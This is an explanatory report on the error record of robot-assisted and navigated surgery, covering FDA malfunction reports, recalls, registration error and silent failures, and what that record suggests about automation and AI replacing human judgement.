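# New failure modes when a skilled procedure is automated: the record of robotic surgery and what it says about AI and human error

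## What is automated in an operation, and how are errors compared?

In robot-assisted surgery, a person controls or guides a machine that holds the instruments or limits where they can go. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the best-known system, da Vinci, in 2000. Surgeons now use such machines on the prostate, womb, bowel, chest and joints, and more than twenty years of malfunction reports, lawsuits and outcome studies document the results. Automation removes some errors but introduces others, and the people who used to catch mistakes may no longer be well placed to do so. The surgical record is therefore relevant to a common claim about automation, and lately about artificial intelligence, that giving a skilled task to a machine removes human error from it.

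### What the machines do

Most of the surgical record concerns teleoperated systems, in which the surgeon steers the instruments from a distance. With Intuitive's da Vinci system, the surgeon sits at a console, usually in the same room as the patient, and moves a pair of hand controllers while watching a magnified three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient. Arms at the operating table copy those movements with small instruments inserted through short incisions. The bedside team (an assistant, a scrub nurse and the anaesthetic staff) changes the instruments and deals with whatever the console surgeon cannot reach.

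The robot is designed to adjust the surgeon's hand movements as it copies them. Its software filters out tremor and scales the movements down, so that three centimetres of hand travel can become one at the instrument's tip. The tips bend like a wrist, which the long, rigid tools of ordinary keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery mostly cannot do. But surgeons lost their sense of touch. Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* that da Vinci had no force feedback until the 2024 model, so surgeons had to judge by eye how hard they were pulling on tissue. None of this automates a decision. The surgeon chooses what to cut, when, and how deep, and the instruments stop when the surgeon's hands stop.

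Orthopaedic arms take over a little more. With Stryker's Mako system, the surgeon plans a knee or hip replacement on a CT scan, then guides a cutting tool carried by a robotic arm. The tool moves freely within the planned region, and the arm pushes back when it reaches the edge. The surgeon still makes the cut, but within limits set by the plan, and those limits can be no more accurate than the system's estimate of where the bone is. This estimate comes from registration, the step that matches the coordinates of a scan or plan to the patient's body. Typically the surgeon touches a series of points on the bone with a tracked probe, and the software fits them to the scan. If the fit is off by three millimetres, the boundary is too, and the arm will push back just as firmly in the wrong place.

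Navigation software also depends on registration, although it doesn't move anything. Cameras or electromagnetic sensors track an instrument, and a screen shows the position of its tip on the patient's scan. Surgeons rely on this software in the spine, sinuses and brain, where the structures they must avoid are often out of sight. Intuitive's lung-biopsy system, Ion, combines this kind of map with a thin, steerable catheter. Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026) includes a standard notice that information from Ion is to be used only as guidance and must not replace a trained physician's decisions. The physician therefore has to catch a wrong position, which is easy only when there is another way to see where the tip is.

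Some experimental robots carry out surgical steps alone, but they account for almost none of the record of ordinary care. Regulators have begun to prepare for them. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reported that the FDA published a 50-page draft in September on what makers of robotically assisted devices should submit, and scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December on devices with autonomous or remote capabilities.

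Most of the evidence from surgery comes from machines that a surgeon controls, so it bears on AI only by comparison. A count of broken da Vinci instruments cannot be used to estimate how often an AI system would misread a scan. The record can show what happened to errors, teams and skills once experts began working through a machine. The comparison is closest for navigation, where software gives a position and a person acts on it, as a doctor might act on an AI system's reading of an X-ray.

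### How many operations

Intuitive (2026) counted 11,710 da Vinci systems in place on 30 June 2026, 12% more than a year before, and about 15% more da Vinci procedures in the second quarter than in the same quarter of 2025. For 2025, Intuitive gave a preliminary figure of about 3,153,000 da Vinci procedures, up from 2,683,000 in 2024. Growth has continued since. *What Intuitive Surgical (ISRG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Bannon, 2026) reports that chief executive Dave Rosa spoke on the October call of more than 10,000 da Vinci procedures a day at nearly 7,000 customers in over 70 countries. These figures cover only one firm and leave out its competitors and all orthopaedic arms.

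A failure mode is a particular way in which a procedure, device or team can go wrong. At the 2025 volume, a failure mode that occurs in one of every 100,000 operations would affect about 32 da Vinci patients a year, but a surgeon who performs 200 operations a year would expect to see it only once in 500 years. Surgeons have traditionally learned what goes wrong from personal experience, which is nearly useless for detecting a fault this rare, and only pooled reports could reveal it.

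### Five properties of an error distribution

People usually compare two methods of operating by their error rates, but a single rate leaves out most of what a patient or a hospital would want to know. A fuller comparison uses the error distribution, which is the whole pattern of errors that a method produces. This distribution has five properties.

Frequency is how often errors happen, and severity is how much harm each one does, from a few lost minutes to a death. It also matters which cases the errors occur in. In US reports from 2000 to 2013, which Keenan and colleagues review, robotic gynaecology and urology had 106 adverse events per 100,000 procedures, while heart, chest, head and neck surgery had 233. Reports are an imperfect measure of errors, but the average of the two figures would still mislead a hospital that mostly removes prostates.

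Visibility is whether anyone can notice the error while there is still time to act. A cut artery is easy to notice because it bleeds, but a navigation screen that shows a screw four millimetres from its true position looks the same as a correct one. A wrong output or missing warning that comes with no sign of a problem is a silent failure. Finally, linkage is the extent to which errors share a source. One surgeon's slip has no bearing on what another surgeon does, whereas a software fault is present in every copy of a device and can produce the same error in many hospitals, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

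The invented figures below show two methods with the same error rate, each over 10,000 operations.

| Property | By hand | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 errors | 100 errors |
| Severity | 20 serious, 80 minor | 5 serious, 95 minor |
| Cases struck | 80 among the 1,000 hardest patients, 20 among the other 9,000 | 10 among the 1,000 hardest patients, 90 among the other 9,000 |
| Visibility | The team notices 90 during the operation | The team notices 40 during the operation |
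| Linkage | 100 separate causes | 60 errors from one software fault, 40 from separate causes |

Operations go wrong 1% of the time whether a surgeon or the machine performs them. But the machine lowers the chance of an error from 8% to 1% for the hardest patients and raises it from about 0.2% to 1% for everyone else. A surgeon who considered only how often errors happen would use the machine for difficult cases and do routine ones by hand. The machine also causes a quarter as many serious errors, and many people would choose it for that reason alone.

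The bottom two rows complicate the comparison. The team misses 10 errors by hand and 60 with the machine. If the hospital records only the errors the team notices, it will count 90 by hand and 40 with the machine, so the machine will seem to make less than half as many errors when the totals are in fact equal. Linkage also has an advantage, because a single software correction could remove 60 errors, while no single correction could remove a hundred unrelated slips. But someone has to find the fault first, and if the 60 unnoticed errors are the same 60 that the software causes, nobody has a reason to look for it.

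### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), still the usual starting point on the subject, gives a reason to expect that automation will rearrange errors as well as reduce them. The paper discusses process industries such as chemical plants, where a computer holds temperatures and flows at their targets and a human operator sits in the control room in case something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement could enlarge the problem it was meant to solve.

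Bainbridge's argument begins with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and wants to remove that person from the system. But designers also make mistakes, which become part of the system. An operator's slip happens once, while a designer's can recur wherever the design is in use. Bainbridge thought such errors could be a major source of trouble but offered no figures, because people who had collected the data were reluctant to publish. Some kinds of error are reported more readily than others, and investigators disagree about where an error began. Both problems also affect counts of surgical errors.

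A designer can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which may be a fairly arbitrary set of tasks that nobody has thought about as a job. The automated tasks tend to be the easy ones, so the remaining tasks are harder on average. They also become harder than they were before, because doing the easy tasks was how the operator kept track of the hard ones.

One of the tasks left to the operator is watching the machine. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 to conclude that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.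 A worse difficulty is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the plant's owners installed it to decide faster than the operator and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is hard to see why human judgement should be good enough for that if it was not good enough to make the decisions.

The last problem is loss of practice. Experienced operators change a process smoothly with few actions, while beginners overshoot and correct, making the process swing around its target. Fine control decays without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the plant also fades, as does the sense of what the process is doing right now. Bainbridge noted that operators on manual plants would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to pick up this sense,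 but a person who has to take over suddenly has no time to do so. Takeover also usually comes when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. On this account, the first generation of automated plants relied on skills that operators had learned by hand and that later operators would not have. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever need to step in.

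Several of Bainbridge's remedies aim to make faults easier to see. A controller that compensates for a developing fault hides it, since the readings stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate. Engineers had counted it as a human strength that performance tends to degrade gradually, but Bainbridge did not want this in computers and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Bainbridge also suggested a period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on simulators, though unforeseen faults cannot be simulated. Where a process can be stopped cheaply and safely, it should stop automatically, but this is not possible for an aircraft in flight or a half-finished operation.

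Bainbridge's paper concludes only that automation does not *necessarily* remove difficulties, and it also reports evidence that automation can help. In one experiment, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots facing an aircraft emergency planned further ahead with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, use a stronger definition of an irony, as a solution that makes the problem bigger, and apply it to training, procedures and design as well as to automation. This is awkward for Bainbridge's own remedies, several of which involve training and design. Neither definition implies that total harm rises when a machine takes over, which would have to be measured.

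The argument also fits some surgical machines better than others. All of them can contain designers' errors, but a da Vinci surgeon is in control throughout and has little in common with a bored operator watching a control room. The robot even seems to reduce the surgeon's workload. Keenan and colleagues cite a comparison in which workload averaged 32 after robotic surgery and 46 after laparoscopic surgery, on a standard questionnaire scored out of 100. The monitoring problem applies more to navigation systems, where the surgeon has to decide whether to trust a screen. The weak point for da Vinci surgeons is the manual method they use when the robot is unavailable or has failed. A surgeon who removes every prostate with the robot never practices the open operation that a breakdown may require.

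## What has gone wrong in robot-assisted operations?

Most public information about malfunctioning surgical robots comes from MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's database of reports about suspected device problems. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events to it, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. A report contains dates, a category (malfunction, injury, death or other) and a short written account, often with a note on what the manufacturer found.

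For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues wrote software to read these accounts in bulk. They searched more than 2.9 million records from 2000 to 2013 for robots used in keyhole surgery and removed duplicates. The software then used lists of medical and mechanical terms to identify what had failed, what happened to the patient and how the team responded, and the researchers checked its output by hand. They ended up with 10,624 reports. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in those years, so there was one report for every 164 operations.

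Reporters had filed 8,061 of these as malfunctions, 1,391 as injuries and 144 as deaths. The other 1,028 had a different label or none. The death label gives the outcome and not the cause, so the 144 is not a count of people killed by broken robots. Alemzadeh and colleagues found a technical problem in 9,377 reports, but only five of those were death reports and 443 were injury reports. The labels also undercount injuries, since 160 reports filed as a malfunction or "other" mentioned one.

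The researchers read the 86 death reports from before 2013 individually. The people who filed them attributed 43 of the deaths to the ordinary risks of surgery, ten to the patient's prior health and six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The remaining 27 reports gave no cause. Fifteen patients died during the operation, five of them after an accidental cut or puncture. Another 64 died afterwards, mostly from infection, heavy bleeding or their existing illness.

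### How the machines fail

The study sorts technical problems into five classes, plus a category for the rest. Some reports fall into more than one class. A conversion means the team stopped using the robot during the operation and finished by another method.

| Class of malfunction | Reports | Share of all 10,624 | Filed as injuries | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 119 | 38 |
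| Electrical arcing and damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 10.5% | 193 | 18 |
| Unintended instrument operation | 1,078 | 10.1% | 52 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 5.0% | 23 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 2.6% | 18 | 145 |
| Other | 5,092 | 47.9% | 55 | 62 |

Pieces break off because of how the instruments work. A da Vinci instrument has a long shaft with jaws, scissors or a hook at the end, and thin tungsten cables run over pulleys inside the shaft to move the tip. The cables can fray or snap, and small parts of the tip can break off inside the patient. In almost all of the 1,557 cases, the team had to stop and look for the missing piece. One of these patients died. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergency robotic surgery, reports that teams sometimes overlook a fragment until it appears on a scan after the operation. In December 2025, Intuitive recalled 2,660 instruments for older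 da Vinci models after complaints about frayed and broken cables increased, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci S, Si Grasping Retractor Instrument* (2026).

Arcing injured more patients than any other class. Surgeons often cut and seal tissue with an electric current at the instrument's tip, and an insulating cover keeps the current from escaping. If the cover tears or burns through, the current can jump to nearby tissue. About one in six arcing reports was an injury report, typically for a burn. One US hospital found that tip covers had failed in 12 of 454 operations, and a quarter of those failures caused significant complications. Arcing may also be hard to notice. Keenan and colleagues point out that damaged insulation can burn tissue well away from where the surgeon is working. One lawsuit they list followed arcing during a bowel operation, after which the patient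 died. The parties settled for an undisclosed sum.

In reports of unintended operation, an instrument moved without a command, switched itself on or off, stuck open or closed, or failed to respond. The study's table lists 1,078 such reports, 10.1% of the total. Its abstract gives 8.6%, and Keenan and colleagues repeat that figure. But 8.6% is also the share of these 1,078 reports that ended in a conversion, so the authors may have copied the wrong percentage into the abstract.

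*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the study, gives several examples in its appendix. During a heart bypass reported in 2008, an arm moved for no known reason, and the device it was holding against the beating heart tipped down and damaged the muscle. The surgeons had to open the chest to repair it. In a case from 2010, a pair of forceps felt stuck, then jumped forward and punctured an artery. In 2012, another arm jumped and its forceps tore the patient's mammary artery, and the team again had to convert to open surgery. Two patients in this class died, and 52 of the reports were of injuries.

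The cause is often mechanical, even when the symptom looks like a software fault. About 37% of the unintended-operation reports also described a broken part, such as a cable or wire. More recently, Intuitive warned in *da Vinci X, Xi Systems Cannula Mount Screws Breakage (2026)* that in some arms, the screws holding the mount for the cannula, the tube through which an instrument enters the body, could break over time. The arm performs normally with five of the six screws broken, but if the sixth also breaks, the mount can come off and the instrument's tip can move unexpectedly. Intuitive knew of one serious incident and told hospitals to check the joint by hand before each operation. That check is sensible, but a warning when the first or second screw broke would have been better.

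System errors usually mean that the robot has detected a fault in itself. For example, each joint of an arm has two position sensors of different types, and the software puts the robot into a safe state if their readings differ by more than a set amount. Several of the most common error codes come from this check. Others come from an incorrect motor voltage or lost communication between parts of the system. The team can clear a recoverable error by restarting, but a non-recoverable one ends the robotic part of the operation.

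This is close to what Bainbridge asked for when she wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously. Only 23 of the 536 system-error reports were injury reports. But the robot sometimes stops at a bad moment for reasons that have little to do with the surgery. *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery* describes two sudden stops during chest operations. One happened when the robot detected an abnormal current while a doctor at the bedside was using an electric scalpel, and the other because the power cable had come unplugged. Engineers can make a self-check less sensitive to avoid unnecessary stops, but then it will miss more real faults.

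Losing the video is more serious for a console surgeon than for a surgeon at an open wound, who can look down. More than half of the 275 video reports involved a conversion, but only 18 were injury reports and none was a death report.

The remaining reports mainly involve broken cables, wires and tubes that had no further consequence, along with faulty power supplies and similar problems. They make up nearly half of the reports but only 55 of the injury reports.

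Some of these failure modes are older than the robot. Surgical instruments have always broken, and stray current can burn a patient in ordinary keyhole surgery too. The robot introduced others, such as a forceps that moves when nobody is moving it, or an instrument that stops because two sensors give conflicting readings.

### Which faults stop an operation

Less common faults caused most of the disruption. System errors and video problems together made up only 7.4% of reports, but they led to 59.2% of the conversions, 82% of the system restarts and about the same share of the operations that teams called off and rescheduled. Broken pieces and arcing appeared in more than three times as many reports but accounted for at most 56 of the 780 conversions.

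This is probably because instruments are easy to replace. An assistant at the bedside can change one in thirty seconds to two minutes, and hospitals keep spares in stock. But the arms, the console and the camera system serve the whole operation, and few hospitals have a spare robot. Timing also matters, since teams found 1,019 of the malfunctions before the operation began, and only 22 of those led them to reschedule or use another method.

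Robots for hip replacement show the same pattern, although they work differently. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) covers 521 MAUDE reports from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failures such as broken handles made up 55.7% of the problems but only 5.3% of the conversions to manual surgery. Software failures made up 9.5% of the problems and 42.7% of the conversions. The most common software failure left the surgeon unable to complete registration, without which the arm has no plan to follow.

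A hospital that wanted fewer interruptions would therefore work on its consoles, cameras and software, while one that wanted fewer burns would inspect its tip covers. Neither could decide what to do first from a count of malfunctions. A conversion requires the team to switch methods partway through an operation, though it is not in itself an injury and may well be the safest choice.

### How far the counts can be trusted

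MAUDE is more useful for showing that an event can happen than for estimating how often it does. Graefe and colleagues quote the FDA's warning that "the incidence or prevalence of an event cannot be determined" from it.

One reason is that many malfunctions go unreported. Alemzadeh and colleagues found malfunction reports in MAUDE for 0.46% of operations, while the failure rates that individual hospitals published averaged 3%, about six times as high. This probably exaggerates the gap, because the 3% is a simple average in which a series of 130 operations counts as much as one of 8,240. Hospitals also counted different things. The largest series, from 11 institutions, included only critical failures and found a rate of 0.4%. A cancer centre in Alabama also counted faults with light cords and ports, and found a rate of 8% in 137 operations. The 12 series in the 2015 appendix that give a number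 of operations total 171 failures in 13,467 operations, or about 1.3%, which is still nearly three times the MAUDE rate.

Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports, so the public record of da Vinci failures comes mostly from the company that makes da Vinci. The law requires the company to report serious injuries and deaths, and its engineers are often the people best able to explain a broken part. But a change in its reporting procedures can look like a change in the machine's safety.

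In 2012, Intuitive changed how it reported malfunctions, mainly broken instrument cables, and reports of broken instruments rose suddenly in the second half of that year. Early in 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery, which probably led to still more reports. The overall rate of reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013. But the combined rate of injuries and deaths stayed near 83 per 100,000 from 2007 onwards. If the machines had suddenly become twice as dangerous, that rate should have risen too.

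The study found 52 reported deaths per 100,000 heart, chest, head and neck operations, compared with about 6 per 100,000 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. It assumed that people report deaths equally often in each field, which is plausible. But the operations in the first group are also harder, and their surgeons had less practice with the robot, so the ninefold difference cannot be attributed to the robot. MAUDE also does not include patients who had the same operations without a robot, so it cannot show whether the robot made those operations safer.

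### Newer counts

*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) continues the MAUDE count from January 2015 to June 2025, with 66,651 reports for an estimated 15.9 million operations. The table compares its rates with rates calculated from the earlier study's totals.

| Reports per 100,000 operations | 2000–2013 | 2015 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 609 | 420 |
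| Injuries | 80 | 55 |
| Deaths | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| Conversions | 45 | 22 |

Every rate fell, and the death rate fell by more than half. Better machines and more experienced teams could explain this, but so could different denominators. Alemzadeh and colleagues divided by US operations, while the 15.9 million appears from Intuitive's annual totals to be a worldwide figure. An American database is likely to miss many events abroad, so the fall is encouraging but its size is uncertain.

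Hsieh and Huang also found much higher rates for the da Vinci SP, which passes its camera and instruments through a single opening. Compared with the standard X and Xi models, the SP had about 30 times the rate of reported injuries, six times the rate of deaths and nine times the rate of conversions. The SP may be used on different patients and for different operations. People may also report minor injuries more readily with an unfamiliar machine, which would help explain why the gap is much wider for injuries than for deaths.

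Intuitive's robots record their own alerts, which gives a more useful count than one that depends on people filing reports. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, reported on a conference talk in which the surgeon Marco Paciotti analysed the company's data on all 1,835,192 operations with the X and Xi robots in 2022. The robot generated at least one fault alert in 2.45% of them, or about 45,000 operations. Teams called off 0.07% of operations and converted 0.05% to another surgical method.

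Intuitive's figures work out to 50 conversions per 100,000 operations, compared with the 22 that Hsieh and Huang found in MAUDE. The gap is much larger for operations called off, at 70 per 100,000 compared with 2. The two sources cover different years and may define these events differently. For instance, Intuitive's data might include operations called off before the first incision. But a gap of more than thirty times would be hard to explain unless many reports were missing from MAUDE.

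The company's data still support the view that the robot is reliable, since only about one operation in 800 was called off or converted. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations. It estimates that a malfunction occurs in 1.0% of operations, forces a conversion in 0.09% and injures the patient in 0.01%, or some 300 patients a year at the 2025 volume of da Vinci surgery. This injury rate is lower than MAUDE's, in part because it includes only injuries that the studies traced to a malfunction, while MAUDE's includes injuries of every kind.

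### Recalls and faults the robot missed

A robot can record an alert only for a fault that it detects. Several recent recalls concern faults that it did not detect. (A recall in the United States can mean a repair or a new instruction as well as the removal of a product.)

The most serious failure involves the da Vinci stapler, which closes a blood vessel with rows of staples and cuts between them. According to the FDA's *Surgical Stapler Reload Recall* (2026), the system sometimes indicated that it had finished firing when the line of staples was incomplete. This left the vessel cut but not fully sealed, and the bleeding could force the surgeon to switch to open surgery. By 23 February 2026, Intuitive, the manufacturer, had reported four serious injuries and one death. In March it told hospitals to stop using the affected staple cartridges, and the FDA gave the recall its most serious classification.

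In another recall, 47 da Vinci 5 surgeon consoles had displays with outdated firmware, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026). One of the two displays could fail, leaving the surgeon without depth perception, or both could fail, leaving no picture. The surgeon would notice a black screen at once, but the system would not register a fault, so the instruments would stay active and keep following the surgeon's hands. Intuitive tells surgeons to take their head out of the viewer, which halts the instruments, or to press the emergency stop. Someone at the bedside can then use another monitor to move the instruments to a safe position before a restart.

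In 2022 Intuitive began to address failures of a screw mechanism that moves an instrument in and out of the patient. It introduced a test so that service technicians could find bent screws before they broke. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) reports that a software error prevented the test from showing technicians whether an arm had passed, so arms that had failed the test stayed in use. In November 2025 Intuitive told hospitals to stop using the affected systems. The recall lists 219 units in more than 40 US states and foreign countries.

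All three are common-cause failures. A surgeon who saw one incomplete staple line might reasonably have blamed bad luck or a difficult vessel, but the manufacturer could compare reports from many surgeons and withdraw the product. The safety test shows the limit of this process, because the remedy for one common-cause failure contained another that took about three years to discover.

### Machine fault or human error?

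MAUDE and the courts seem to give opposite answers about who or what is to blame. Alemzadeh and colleagues read 410 injury reports from before 2013 and found that a device malfunction figured in 62% of them and a mistake by the surgeon or staff in only 7.1%. Keenan and colleagues reviewed 61 US malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021 and concluded that most claims relate to human error. Plaintiffs alleged negligent surgery in 82.2% of cases, a missed or wrong diagnosis in 46.7%, delayed treatment in 35.6% and a lack of informed consent in 31.1%. Many made several claims at once. (These percentages fit 45 cases better than 61, so they may describe only the later years.)

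The difference comes largely from how cases enter each collection. People file a MAUDE report because they suspect a device, so a surgeon who cuts the wrong structure with a working robot may never appear there. A malpractice suit is a claim that a professional or hospital fell short, and the injury has to be bad enough to justify the cost of suing. A broken tip that the team finds in ten minutes can lead to a MAUDE report but is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. The largest award that Keenan and colleagues list, about $5 million, followed a hysterectomy in which the robot may have worked perfectly, but the patient died of sepsis from an undetected bowel perforation.

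Defendants won 77.8% of the verdicts from 2014 to 2021, so the lawsuits are better evidence of what patients' lawyers argue than of what surgeons did wrong. In some cases, patients also blamed the robot. One patient alleged both a malfunction and improper use after an arm reportedly moved by itself during a gallbladder operation and cut the liver. The case settled for $700,000.

The 62% figure is also less certain than it looks. In the full set of 1,391 injury reports up to the end of 2013, the researchers' software found a technical problem in only 443, or 32%. Their manual review and their software may have applied different standards, but the injury reports that arrived in 2013, amid the publicity, also seem to have involved far fewer malfunctions than the earlier ones. Another group, whose work Alemzadeh and colleagues summarise, examined 50 injuries and deaths from robotic gynaecology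 in the same database and attributed 14% to technical failure, 21% to operator error and 65% to causes not directly related to the robot. Researchers can evidently get very different results from MAUDE, depending on which reports they choose and how they classify them.

Injuries are hard to sort by cause because many have several. In one heart or chest operation that Alemzadeh and colleagues describe, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with a non-recoverable error. The team lacked adequate training for this. The surgeon carried on, holding the camera by hand, instead of switching to another surgical method. The operation became very long, gas escaped from the body cavity it was holding open, and the patient was injured. The failed part started the sequence, but better training or a different decision might have prevented the injury.

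Even a pure malfunction usually results from a person's mistake. The FDA assigns a cause to each recall. It attributed the outdated firmware to "process change control", meaning that the manufacturer had mismanaged a change in production, and the test without a result to "process control". The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci 5* (2025) attributes a faulty connector in 144 other da Vinci 5 consoles, which could delay or end an operation, to "device design". These were human errors of the kind Bainbridge expected from designers, though no surgeon or nurse did anything wrong. A study that divides injuries between the device and the surgical team will count such errors against the device.

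## How does guidance software mislead surgeons without an alarm?

Surgical teams usually notice a snapped cable or a black screen, whether or not the robot detects the fault. A wrong position on a navigation screen gives no sign that it is wrong, and the surgeon may have nothing to check it against. Some of these errors come from a faulty part or a software bug. Others can occur even when every part is working, because of how the software matches a scan to the patient.

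### Registration error

Registration gives the software a rule for converting positions on the scan into positions in the room. Bone does not stretch, so the rule needs only a rotation *R*, which turns the scan to match the way the patient is lying, and a shift *t*, which slides it into place. A point *p* on the scan lies at *q* = *Rp* + *t* in the room.

The software chooses the rotation *R* and translation *t* that bring the marker points the surgeon has touched closest to the same points on the scan. Small gaps usually remain because nobody touches the markers perfectly, and the size of these gaps measures the fit. But the surgeon will operate somewhere else, often several centimetres away, where a good fit at the markers does not guarantee accuracy.

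One reason is that the effect of a rotation error grows with distance from the axis of rotation. An error of angle θ moves a point at distance *d* from the axis by 2*d* sin(θ/2). Suppose the markers are all on the face, within 30 mm of the axis, and the rotation is off by one degree. The markers move by at most about 0.5 mm, well within the imprecision of touching skin with a probe, but a target 100 mm from the axis moves by about 1.7 mm. Markers spread around the target would reduce this error, but a surgeon cannot touch points deep inside the skull before the operation begins.

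An error in the shift may leave no gap at the markers. If the skin under every marker has moved 3 mm in the same direction since the scan, the software will calculate a shift that is wrong by 3 mm. The gaps at the markers will be zero, but every position on the screen will be off by 3 mm. A tracker that slips after registration has a similar effect, because the software measured the fit before the slip. A good fit therefore rules out only errors that differ from one marker to the next. The surgeon can also touch a landmark with the probe and check whether the screen shows it there, but this check works best when the landmark is close to the target.

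Navigation systems have alarms, but they detect only some errors. For example, Acclarent's TruDi, a system for sinus surgery, surrounds the patient's head with a magnetic field and tracks the head with a sensor patch on the forehead. The surgeon traces the head with a probe to register the scan to the patient. The *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2020) lists the system's accuracy as within 2 mm for the position of an instrument's tip and within six degrees for its angle. When nearby metal distorts the field, the crosshairs on the screen turn yellow, and if the metal is close enough, the instrument disappears from the picture. A patch that slips on the forehead doesn't distort the field, so it doesn't trigger this warning. The manual's instructions for what to do if accuracy seems to be affected help only surgeons who have noticed a problem.

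### Wrong cuts and a missing warning

Errors like these do reach patients. In *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (2026), Rowe and Rowe read 140 reports about joint-replacement systems that Australia's medical regulator received between July 2012 and December 2025. They sorted the reports both by the regulator's categories and by what had happened. Four systems had more than one report. These systems guide the surgeon in different ways, and their reports differ too.

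| System | How it guides the surgeon | A recurring problem | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mako | An arm resists movement past the planned boundary | Cuts deeper than planned | 9 of 45 |
| ROSA | An arm positions a guide for an ordinary saw | Cuts that differ from the plan | 27 of 46 |
| Zimmer CAS/ORTHOsoft | A screen shows positions and angles | A result that differs from the one on screen | 8 of 15 |
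| NAVIO/Cori | Software limits a tracked, handheld cutting tool | No warning of a notch in the thigh bone | 11 of 33 |

The Mako reports describe cuts that went 1.5 to 3 mm too deep even though the boundary was active. A registration error could cause this, but some teams had to restart the system and reset the arm's position, which suggests that the arm's own position tracking had sometimes failed. In one ROSA report, the plan was to remove 9.5 mm of bone and the system's own check flagged no problem, but the cut measured 13 mm. The team found the error by physically inspecting the cut, without relying on the software.

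The eight Zimmer reports are the clearest examples of silent failure. Most often, the screen wrongly indicated that the surgeon had restored the hip's offset (the sideways distance between the thigh bone and the centre of the joint) or aligned the implant properly. None of the eight mentions an error message during the operation. In Rowe and Rowe's example, scans and an examination revealed the problem only after surgery.

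With NAVIO/Cori, a safety feature failed. In a knee replacement, cutting too far into the front of the thigh bone leaves a notch, which makes a later fracture above the implant more likely. The software is supposed to warn the surgeon if the plan risks this. Between January and April 2025, the regulator received 11 reports that it had not. Only one describes a consequence, an aggressive cut that the surgeon smoothed by hand. But a surgeon who is used to the warning may take its absence as a sign that the cut is safe. Researchers have studied this habit in many kinds of supervision.

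All 11 reports concern the same software problem, yet they appear under four categories: five under protective measures, three under software failure, two under output problems and one under mechanical failure. Someone monitoring a single category would have found at most five. Only nine of the ROSA reports had the code for an output problem, but Rowe and Rowe found 27 wrong cuts, spread over eight categories, by reading the descriptions. Inconsistent labels can make one fault look like several unrelated ones, even though common-cause failures should be the easiest to find in a national database because they repeat.

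None of these numbers can be turned into a rate. Australian hospitals performed 28,008 robotic operations on bones and joints in the financial year 2023–24, up from 20,876 the year before, but Rowe and Rowe found comparable totals for only those two years and none for each system. The share of ROSA reports that describe a wrong cut, 59%, does not measure how often ROSA cuts wrongly. The yearly totals don't track risk either. Reports fell from 26 in 2023 to 16 in 2024, then tripled to 48 in 2025, when seven of the notch reports arrived on one day, probably in one batch from the manufacturer. Industry filed 137 of the 140 reports. Australia made reporting compulsory for hospitals in March 2026, so the count will probably rise again even if the machines do not change.

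Silent failures are also likely to be missing from the database, since nobody reports a cut that is 2 mm too deep unless somebody measures it. The database could therefore contain most of the broken pins but very few of the positioning errors.

These systems can still be more accurate than a surgeon working by hand. *Use of the VELYS Robotic‐Assisted Solution in knee arthroplasty* (Morrison, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of a newer robot and concluded that it positioned implants more accurately. In one study on cadavers, alignment errors of more than three degrees were less common with the robot than with conventional instruments. Morrison and colleagues thought the evidence that patients did better was weak, and 16 of the 25 papers had some conflict of interest involving the manufacturer. A machine could plausibly improve the typical cut and still occasionally make a bad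 one that nobody expects.

### The TruDi reports

The most serious public allegations about misleading guidance concern TruDi. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on sale for about three years. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. The later reports described injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025.

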